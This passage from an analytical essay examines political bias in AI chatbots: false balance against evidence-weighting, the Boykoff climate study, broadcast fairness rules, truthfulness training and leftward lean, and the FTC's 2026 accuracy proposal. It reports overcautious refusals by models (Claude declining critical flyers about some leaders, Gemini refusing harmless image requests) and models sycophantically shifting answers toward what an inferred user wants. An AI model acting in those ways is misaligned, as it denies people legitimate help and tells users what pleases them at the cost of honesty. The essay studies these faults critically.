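Fisher and colleagues also tested their categories on models that are now old. GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers to questions asking for a political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in about 21%. GPT-4o was also the judge, and a human check found only 75% agreement with its labels. In the *Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 was one-sided four times out of five, even though a model scores better on both tests if it includes more than one view. The results probably differ because the tests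 used different model versions, questions and judges.

Another response is to give up on a neutral centre. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026) objects that tests of a model's answers rely too heavily on a "true neutral center", and proposes judging a model by whether its information is accurate and its sources are visible. The minimum-wage chatbot could meet both conditions by linking to all six findings in its overview, but the reader would still not know about the other four. The paper also found that ChatGPT repeatedly opened Wikipedia during its searches but rarely cited it. Visible sources would help more if they included every page a model read, though readers would still miss findings that its searches never returned.

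## Whether an unbiased answer must balance the sides when the evidence does not

Suppose ten sound studies have tested a claim that the left accepts and the right rejects, and nine support it. A chatbot that describes one study from each side has treated the sides equally, but a reader who takes the two studies as typical will think 50% of the studies support the claim, which is 40 points too low. If the chatbot instead cites all ten, the reader will get the right impression, but an auditor who counts citations will find nine for the left and one for the right.

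The first chatbot's mistake is false balance, giving two sides equal weight when the evidence for them is very unequal. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted writing, traces it to journalists' good intention of presenting both sides so that readers can form their own opinions. This works for questions with no correct answer, but some journalists do the same with questions of fact.

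A chatbot can reduce the conflict by explaining both sides' reasoning at equal length and separately stating how strong the evidence is, for example that nine of the ten studies support the claim. This may not be enough. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites a 2020 study in which false claims swayed people even when a fact-check came with them. A count of studies is also only a rough guide, since one large trial can outweigh nine small surveys.

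### Balance in climate coverage

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from newspapers. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for news articles from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned "global warming". They found 3,543 and sampled roughly every sixth, for a total of 636. They then coded how the sampled articles covered whether humans were contributing to the warming and what to do about it. In a pilot, the two researchers coded articles separately and agreed 93% of the time.

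The results for the first question, based on 340 relevant articles, were:

| Coverage of the human contribution to warming | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Gave only the case that humans contribute | 5.9% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised doubts about it | 6.2% |

Boykoff and Boykoff defined bias as divergence from the scientific consensus, not as a liberal or conservative slant. They took the consensus mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Balanced articles became common from 1990, when the subject had become more political and a small group of sceptics had started to appear regularly in the news.

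Reporters rarely have the time or training to check a scientific claim, so they may quote an opponent instead. Interest groups can take advantage of this habit. In a plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate policy proposed a $600,000 media campaign, whose success they would measure partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Interest groups could use the same tactic on a chatbot that gave equal space to any two published positions.

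The results for the second question are weaker evidence of false balance. Of 367 articles about what to do, 78.2% gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, because scientists broadly agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts their finding about the science, objects that they confuse scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because how fast to cut emissions depends partly on how much people should pay now to protect later generations, which climate research can't settle.

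The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* goes further and calls Boykoff and Boykoff's study a case for censorship. The study names the institute among the lobby groups that influenced US climate policy, so the institute had an interest in the matter. Its charge also overlooks what Boykoff and Boykoff recommend. They considered the articles closest to the science to be those that gave both sides but emphasised the human contribution, so a newspaper could follow the evidence and still report the sceptics' view.

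### Rules for broadcasters and Wikipedia

Institutions that require balance have mostly not required equal time. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to include contrasting views. Under this rule, known as the Fairness Doctrine, stations could decide how to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, reasoning that the airwaves had room for only a limited number of stations.

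Politicians also used the doctrine against their opponents. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later admitted to a strategy of using it to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters", hoping they would find it too expensive to continue. When the FCC abolished the doctrine, it argued that the rule had discouraged stations from covering controversial issues at all. A similar rule for chatbots might have the same effect, because developers could comply most easily by making the model refuse political questions.

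British broadcasters must present news with "due impartiality". Ofcom, the regulator, interprets "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme, and its code does not require equal time for every view. In 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson falsely claimed on BBC radio that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. Ofcom found that the programme had broken its accuracy rule by not challenging the claim sufficiently, rather than by inviting a sceptic.

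Wikipedia's "due weight" rule comes closest to a formula. Editors must cover significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not their popularity with the public or editors. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't present a flat Earth as a serious alternative. In the ten-study example, the rule would favour the answer that cites studies nine to one.

Each of these rules depends on someone's judgement. FCC commissioners decided which issues were controversial, Ofcom decides what is appropriate, and Wikipedia's editors decide which sources are reliable. A chatbot's developer has to make similar decisions about far more subjects, usually without publishing reasons that users could challenge.

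### The case against relying on the evidence

An instruction to follow the evidence works only if someone knows what the evidence shows. Whoever decides that a question is settled can end the debate, and if that decision is wrong, users may never see the arguments that would have exposed the mistake. Giving each side equal space is a crude rule, but it limits that power.

Published research can also misrepresent the evidence. Suppose researchers carry out 200 equally sound studies of a policy, and half find that it works. If journals publish 90 of the favourable studies but only 10 of the others, nine out of ten published studies will support the policy. A chatbot that reported the published results in proportion would overstate the evidence that the policy works, even though it described the literature correctly.

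Experts may share a political lean, which may affect their results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reply that this pattern depends on a coding error that in effect left out 80 contradictory results from four teams.

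The link with ideology is therefore doubtful, but the spread of results is itself a problem. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, the teams' 1,253 statistical models estimated effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. If reasonable methods can produce either answer from the same data, even a large majority of studies may agree simply because certain methods are fashionable.

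Experts have also dismissed claims that they later had to reconsider. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. A year later, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. In May 2021, 18 other scientists argued in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable, and Facebook dropped its ban that month. US intelligence agencies have since disagreed about which is more likely, mostly with low confidence. A chatbot that treated the laboratory hypothesis as disproved in 2020 would have repeated the certainty of prominent experts without enough evidence to justify it.

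This is a strong argument against false certainty, but a weaker one for equal space. In 2020 a chatbot could have answered that most virologists favoured a natural origin for Covid-19 over a lab leak, and that nobody had direct proof of either. That answer would have favoured one side without needing a retraction later. A chatbot can also judge evidence well and still make mistakes. If it calls 100 claims 95% likely, about five of them should turn out to be false. Giving both sides equal space on all 100 would avoid endorsing those five, but it would mislead readers about the other 95.

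Experts' politics are most worrying when a conclusion depends on debatable choices, as in the immigration experiment. They are less worrying when researchers using separate methods in countries with very different politics reach the same result, as they have on the cause of recent warming.

### Truthfulness training and a leftward lean

If the evidence favoured one side often enough, a model trained to be truthful might come to look partisan. This matters because US policy asks for models that are both "truth-seeking" and neutral. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, ran an early test with reward models, which score answers during tuning. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, separately on four sets of true and false answers or statements. The sets covered school science, facts from Wikipedia,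 questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts written by AI.

The reward models learned to give true statements higher scores. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences instead of facts, also leaned left.

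The researchers tested two explanations for the lean. They ruled out political content in the training sets, because there was very little of it and they had removed what they found. The other explanation was style, since true statements and left-leaning ones might share turns of phrase. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that could learn only from sequences of up to three words. Style seemed to explain the lean for the AI-written facts but not for the other three sets, although such a simple model could miss subtler similarities.

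In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model accepts the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right more often reject. A harmless model avoids prejudice and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive morality. Hagendorff offers no new data but cites Fulay and colleagues to support the point about honesty.

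The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. When the regression coefficients are added up, the truth-trained models scored the left-leaning statement 0.23 points higher on labour unions but only 0.07 higher on climate change. They scored the right-leaning statement 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation. If respect for science had caused the lean, the lean should have been much stronger on climate change than on unions. Many political statements also express values, and a higher score from a model trained on school science can't establish that a value is true.

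Harmlessness is a more plausible cause of the lean in commercial chatbots, because their developers choose which harms to train against. Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative approach might give more weight to loyalty, authority and tradition. In that case, the lean comes from the developer's choice of values and isn't an inevitable result of telling the truth.

Pre-training is another possible explanation for the 2024 result. Careful factual writing and left-leaning opinions may often appear together on the web. If so, training a model to prefer such writing could also make it prefer those opinions. This would fit the evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances track their training data, but left the relationship between stances and factual accuracy to later work.

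Later studies conflict on the effect of model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters with parties. But Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Peng and colleagues in which size did not predict a model's position.

Evidence that models adapt to the user makes it harder to argue that they lean mainly because they are truthful. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Those that leaned furthest left tended to move the most. The facts are the same whoever asks, so a lean that changes with the user must come at least partly from something other than the facts, such as a tendency to write what the user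 seems to want.

The same tendency could cause false balance if models retreated from settled science whenever a user expressed doubt. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) looked for this in 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models. None of the models retreated into false balance. Llama, one of the three, used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when a user was strongly sceptical about climate change.

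That firmness varied with the conversation. Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. In longer conversations about climate change, it rebutted myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly. On abortion and LGBT rights, by contrast, *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models tended to avoid a yes or no and give balanced answers. Asserting settled science while balancing moral questions is roughly what due weight would require, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

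### Criticism of leaders with different records

A similar conflict arises when a chatbot writes about political leaders, because some have much worse records than others. In July 2026 the press reported a study under headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The study, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), counted how often models refused to write criticism, but did not measure how critical they were when they agreed to write it.

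The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent ten models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Two of the seven kinds of request were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones.

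The models behind this average differed widely. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% for the restrictive places and 16% for the others. Claude wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. In some refusals, Claude cited a rule against targeting any political figure, though it evidently did not apply that rule to Trump.

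The models' opinions did not show a preference for autocrats. They refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for each group. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to answer that there was no good reason to join a protest against the restrictive ones, but many of these answers were warnings about danger. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of them, compared with 12% for the permissive governments. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) similarly found that eight models were unfavourable to authoritarian leaders in English, though less so in Mandarin.

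DeepSeek's models were an exception on China. One of them gave 60 opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions, all favourable. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, DeepSeek also favoured China but rated some Western leaders highly too.

Equal treatment requires different things for different requests. Someone who asks for a critical flyer has already chosen a side, so a model that helps critics of one leader should be equally willing to help critics of another. A leader's worse record is no reason to refuse that leader's critics more often, and if anything it gives them more to write about.

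On an open question about leaders' records, a model that applies the same standard to everyone should criticise a president who has jailed 100 journalists more than one who has jailed none. Criticising them equally would be false balance. As with the unequal suspensions on Twitter, unequal results don't prove that the standard was unequal. An auditor would need to check whether the model criticises the same conduct equally severely whoever is responsible, as *Poli-Bias* did by swapping the countries in invented cases.

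A model might also have a good reason to treat requests about some countries differently. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and a protester in Thailand could go to prison for insulting the king. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits a concern about safety. But a model could warn the user and still write the flyer. Safety also doesn't explain why requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

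The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of the refusals, but training data are one possibility. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* of how text influenced by governments affects models. ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese.

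A government can skew the results of any rule that weighs views by how often they appear, because silencing critics and repeating its own message changes the proportions of the available text without changing the evidence. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher whom Tang quotes, suggests that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of a state's account as thousands of independent voices.

Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, distinguishes refusals to criticise a government from distorted answers to factual questions. The distinction is useful because the two faults need different tests. Researchers can compare refusal rates without agreeing on which leader is worse, but they need that agreement to judge the content of an answer.

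### Which questions the conflict affects

Balance and evidence conflict only when the evidence is lopsided and the political sides disagree about it. Requests about climate change show how much depends on the question:

| Request | Do balance and evidence conflict? |
|---|---|
| Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Yes, because the evidence strongly favours one answer and some politicians reject it |
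| How far will the sea rise by 2100? | Only slightly, because an accurate answer gives a range |
| Should the country tax carbon? | Only on facts such as the effect on emissions, and not on how much cost is acceptable |
| Write a speech against a carbon tax | No, unless the speech relies on false claims |

On the carbon tax, a chatbot can weight claims about emissions by the evidence and give equal space to different views about who should pay. If it uses the evidence on emissions to favour one view about who should pay, it turns a scientific consensus into a political endorsement. Giving equal space to every claim about emissions presents a well-supported estimate as just another opinion.

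This conflict arises in tests of equal treatment when one of the paired requests has a false premise. An essay arguing that vaccines cause autism can't contain evidence as good as an essay arguing that they don't. An auditor who requires equally strong evidence in both would reward a model for inventing evidence in the first or presenting weak evidence in the second. The auditor would do better to leave such pairs out, or to compare only whether the model is equally courteous and explains its corrections equally well.

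The choice of questions can also make an accurate model look partisan. If an auditor asks only about climate change and vaccines, true answers will mostly displease the right. On the safety of nuclear power compared with coal, or the effect of rent control on the supply of rental housing, the weight of evidence is more awkward for many people on the left. A model that follows the evidence should report the evidence just as plainly on those subjects, whereas a model that leans left might present both sides instead.

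## Whether correcting for group fairness is itself political bias

A correction meant to make a model fairer between groups can also make its output less faithful to the evidence. In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for historical scenes got images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024), and the tool apparently refused to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped it from generating images of people.

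Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people when a user asked for images such as football players or someone walking a dog. Its users live all over the world, and Google assumed they would not want to see only one ethnicity. If a user specified "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in a particular historical setting, the tool should have drawn exactly that.

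Raghavan gave two reasons why it didn't. The tuning failed to allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people. The model also became more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive and refused them. Raghavan called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

### Three verdicts on the same picture

The designers of Gemini's image tool saw its tuning as a fairness measure, similar in spirit to demographic parity but applied to pictures instead of decisions. A picture of Nazi troops that includes a Black soldier is historically inaccurate. Critics saw the tuning as a political slant. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that these critics included Elon Musk and called Google "woke". Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as often playing down or ignoring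 white people.

These verdicts are compatible because they concern different things. Google's standard applies to a set of pictures, since one picture of one person can't show a range, while the historical standard applies to each picture separately. The critics objected to a pattern of mistakes that kept replacing white people with others. Mistakes such as extra fingers would make the pictures just as inaccurate, but nobody would call them left-wing.

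The pictures of Nazi soldiers are weak evidence of a political slant, because it is hard to see which side would want them. The refusals are stronger evidence. If a tool draws "a Black teacher in a classroom" but declines to draw a white one, it treats similar requests differently, and readers can see this without knowing any history. A paired-prompt test that changed only the race in each request would have exposed the problem before the launch.

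### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating some hidden corrections as deception of consumers. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An executive order of December 2025 had directed it to explain when the Act overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC responded with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commissioners approved for public comment by two votes to none. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal.

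The FTC argues that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints", and that users therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the goals they give it and to answer truthfully. On this theory, a company that secretly steers answers towards another goal is likely to mislead them. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts.

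Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains two limits on the theory. False statements that a model produces because of technical limitations, known as hallucinations, don't count as deception, although misleading claims about how often they occur might. A company can also avoid liability by telling people what its model is designed to do. The notice has to be prominent enough to change what they expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

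The distinction between steering and hallucination differs from the one between bias and variance, because technical limitations can produce errors that all go in the same direction. If models overstated Kamala Harris's favourability because they had too little information about her, the FTC's theory would not cover the error, even though it would clearly be statistical bias.

The premise about users' expectations has less support than the rest of the theory. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces one of the FTC's figures, that more than 90% of users don't fact-check what AI tells them, to a *Forbes* column citing research by Anthropic. But people may skip checking because they trust the answer or because a mistake would matter little. The figure also can't show whether they expect a picture of a dog walker to show the most likely dog walker or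 a range of people.

The proposal's legal reasoning is narrower than its language, which suggests a campaign against left-wing chatbots. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the proposal covers claims about models, not claims that models make. A company could build as progressive a chatbot as it liked, as long as it did not represent the chatbot as something else. But the FTC treats merely offering an AI system as such a representation. Moriarty, who advised a previous FTC chair, notes that the Commission rejected a similar argument in the *International Harvester* case, because treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". Sayyed (2026) likewise argues that the theory departs from the Commission's own standards for deception.

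### Colorado's law on discrimination by AI

The FTC singles out one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race. It never took effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the state replaced it with a narrower law weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026. Moriarty says the new version uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans.

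The FTC thinks the revision left the main problem in place. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the Commission reads the new law as making AI companies liable when customers use their products in a discriminatory way. A developer who fears being sued might then alter the product's output in advance.

Suppose a bank buys a tool that estimates how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. To avoid a lawsuit, the developer raises the scores of one group until the bank approves both groups at the same rate, and doesn't mention the change. The bank thinks it has the best available estimates, but the developer deliberately made some of them wrong. This is the FTC's strongest kind of case, and it would be just as strong if the developer had raised the scores of people from its home town.

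The FTC argues that intending to obey state law would be no defence for the developer. It adds that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. The FTC's announcement (2026) goes further, stating that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into advancing the state's ideological objectives.

But the law would have to require deception, and the developer in the example could have told the bank about the change. Sayyed argues that the FTC undermines its own case for pre-emption by accepting disclosure as a remedy. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) accordingly advises companies to consider whether they adequately explain when a system prioritizes something other than accuracy.

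### Objections to the proposal and replies to them

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties research centre, wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) challenge the account of what people expect, arguing that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including civil rights law, and not to face discrimination when applying for a job or a flat. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies that use AI for such decisions prove that their systems don't discriminate. On this view, a company that complies with Colorado's law gives people what they expect.

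The best reply is that a loan applicant expects lawful treatment, while the bank buying the system also expects honest estimates, so a hidden adjustment could satisfy the applicant but mislead the bank. The poll doesn't settle this because respondents said what the law should require, not what they think a score means. Still, a bank knows that lending tools must comply with civil rights law, so it can hardly claim to be surprised by every adjustment made for that purpose.

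EPIC also argues that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice under Section 5. It causes substantial injury, such as the loss of a home or job, and no benefit outweighs that injury. People can't reasonably avoid it because they rarely choose which tools an employer or landlord uses. On this argument, the FTC would be encouraging companies to break the Act it enforces if it discouraged them from following state laws.

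The FTC could answer that unequal results don't always come from discrimination, as the unequal suspensions on Twitter showed, so a company that equalises results may be distorting accurate output. This argument is somewhat persuasive against a law that penalises every unequal result, but less so against Colorado's, since even its original definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) favours a uniform national policy on AI and agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state rules could do harm, but it thinks the FTC's statement needs substantial revision. One of its objections is that companies already warn their users. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", Google warns that Gemini may provide "inaccurate or offensive content", and none of the policies ICLE examined promises complete neutrality. ICLE concludes that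 a reasonable person would not expect perfect accuracy.

However, warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes does not tell them that someone has chosen the direction of those mistakes. Customers who had read a sign saying that a shop's scales were imprecise would still feel cheated if the shop had set the scales to read 50 grams heavy. ICLE's point is stronger against the claim that companies promised neutrality in the first place. ICLE dismisses Grok's description of itself as "truth-seeking" as advertising puffery, which courts don't treat as a promise.

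ICLE objects mainly on free speech grounds. It argues that companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose training material and set policies for a model's answers, so the First Amendment protects those answers much as it protects search engine results. It cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which rejected government efforts to correct the balance of views on social media. Even false statements usually have some protection. The digital rights group EFF (2026) similarly objects that the FTC would decide which outputs are accurate enough. It argues that only individual factual claims can be accurate, not a language model's behaviour as a whole.

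The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and leaving editorial judgement alone. This argument is strongest when there is direct evidence of a hidden goal, such as an instruction to change historical facts. Without such evidence, the FTC would have to show that the answers were distorted, which means deciding what the undistorted ones would have been. That is easy for a picture of Nazi soldiers, but for an answer about whether to tax carbon, the FTC would have to choose among the rival baselines that statisticians, fairness researchers and media critics use.

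ICLE also thinks that competition can do much to correct bias, and cites Gemini, which Google changed quickly after public criticism of its pictures. But people could see at once that those pictures were wrong. They would be much less likely to notice a chatbot that overstated a group's share of some benefit by three percentage points, so competition would do little to correct it.

Both organisations reject the claim about state laws. EPIC argues that only Congress can override them, and that it has repeatedly declined to. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act, and notes that state consumer protection laws have long operated alongside the Act. Arnold & Porter sets out the FTC's best reply, which is that a state law can be an obstacle to a federal one without contradicting it. For example, Colorado's law might push developers into changes that are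 hard to describe fully to every user.

That reply depends on a doctrine that courts have narrowed. Moriarty recalls that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the doctrine "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The proposal does not name a conflict. It states only that federal law overrides a state law "to the extent" that the two conflict, which would be true even if no state law conflicted with federal law.

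### Whether a correction has to cost accuracy

In a proposed policy, the FTC says that developers might pursue "equity" while hiding "the loss of accuracy" that equity requires. The proposal therefore assumes that correcting for fairness makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* replies that this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems.

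A good mathematical argument supports the FTC's position. If a developer has already found the most accurate possible system for a task, requiring equality between groups can't make it more accurate, because the requirement only rules out some of the options. When the groups differ, the requirement often makes the system less accurate, as equal flagging rates could for the misinformation filter.

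But the argument applies only to a system that is already as accurate as possible, and many are not. EPIC points to the FTC's own case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The Commission found that the system had caused substantial injury, especially to women and to Black, Asian and Latino customers, and it faulted the company for failing to test the accuracy of the matches. Because a false match is an error as well as an injury to the customer, reducing false matches among the groups they harmed most would have made the system both fairer and more accurate.

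The argument also depends on the system predicting the right thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a tool that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The tool predicted each patient's treatment costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. It predicted costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. But Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment in the extra-care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

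The researchers then trained versions of the tool on the same data to predict different things, and looked at the 3% of patients to whom each version gave the highest scores:

| What the tool predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

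Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected and also found about 40% more of the illness. It was worse only at finding expensive patients, which was not the programme's purpose. An insurer forecasting next year's spending would have been right to prefer the original version. A claim that a correction "reduces accuracy" is therefore incomplete without specifying what the system is meant to predict.

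A defender of the FTC could object that this wasn't a fairness correction, because nobody required equal results or adjusted scores by race. The researchers replaced a bad measure with a better one, and the FTC doesn't object to that in its proposal. This is a reasonable point, but the researchers discovered the bad measure by comparing racial groups. A law that makes developers look for such gaps may lead some of them to equalise results artificially and others to find mistakes like this one. The FTC's theory might even count against the original tool, if a company sold it as a measure of medical need without disclosing that it predicted cost.

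### When a correction moves output towards the truth

Where there is a true value, the formula for statistical bias gives an exact condition. Let b be the bias before the correction and c the average change that the correction makes. The new bias is b + c, which is smaller than the old one when

|b + c| < |b|

This holds only if c has the opposite sign to b and is less than twice its size. A correction therefore helps if it moves in the opposite direction to an existing error and any overshoot is smaller than that error. If there was no error, any correction creates one.

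Suppose, with made-up figures, that a developer tunes an image generator so that half of the people it draws are women:

| Request | True share of women | Share before tuning | Share after tuning | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 45% | 15% | 50% | 30 points | 5 points |
| Nursery teachers | 90% | 99% | 50% | 9 points | 40 points |
| Medieval monks | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |

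The same rule makes the results more accurate for the doctors but less accurate for the monks. For the nursery teachers, it pushes in the right direction but much too far. Gemini's historical pictures went wrong in the same way as the monks, because Google applied a correction designed for one kind of request to another kind, where the facts were known and there was nothing to correct.

For a request such as a picture of "someone walking a dog", there may be no true value to measure bias against. The user probably wants a pleasant picture, not a sample of the world's dog walkers. In that case, showing a range of people does not make the output less accurate, but it is still a choice based on values, as is keeping whatever mix of people the training data produced. Critics can call either choice political, but no fact can show that either is wrong.

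When a score estimates a fact, such as how ill a patient is, the size of the gap between two groups doesn't show whether a correction is justified. Obermeyer and colleagues could tell that the hospital tool was wrong because they had independent evidence of illness, including diagnoses and test results. If those records had shown that Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, raising Black patients' scores would have made the tool less accurate, however unequal the enrolment was.

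The same check applies to a chatbot's answers. Suppose someone asks which of two neighbourhoods has more illegal drug use. Police make three times as many arrests in the first because they patrol it more heavily, but reliable surveys find the same rate of use in both. A chatbot that reports equal use is following the better measure, even if a reader who knows only the arrest figures suspects it of political correctness. If the surveys also found three times as much use in the first neighbourhood, an answer of equal use would be false, even if it were meant to be fair to both.

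## Whether bias requires intent: the wording of US government contracts

Google deliberately tuned its image generator to show a range of people, but it didn't intend the tool to draw Black Nazi soldiers. Whether those pictures were biased may depend on whether bias lies in the developer's intent or in the output itself. Since 2025, the US federal government has required the language models it buys to be neutral, so the distinction now has legal consequences. The government's rules have used both standards, sometimes in the same sentence.

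A newspaper can be slanted deliberately or unintentionally. An owner may declare that the paper supports a party and print editorials saying so. Readers know about this slant and can allow for it. The news pages may also lean without anyone planning it, for example because most of the reporters live in the same few neighbourhoods and call the same experts. This is harder for readers to allow for because nobody has told them about it.

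Under a standard based on intent, developers are responsible only for what they chose, which seems fair when a model learns from more documents than anyone could read. The standard also protects accurate answers, since a developer who aims only at the truth does nothing wrong if the truth helps one party. But suppose two models give identical answers, one because its developer told it to favour the left and the other because its developer never noticed that the training data leaned left. Only the first would violate an intent standard, although users of both would read the same text.

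Judging a model by its developer's intent can even give the opposite result from judging it by its answers. Gab's model Arya is biased to the right if judged by the company's conservative aims, but to the left if judged by its answers in *The Washington Post*'s test.

Most tests of bias measure effects rather than intent. The formula for statistical bias has no term for motive, and a paired-prompt test compares only the answers. It is harder to apply either standard, effects or intent, to a developer who discovers a lean, could easily reduce it and decides not to, because the developer never aimed for the lean but has chosen to leave it in place.

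### The wording of Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, and describes the government as "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

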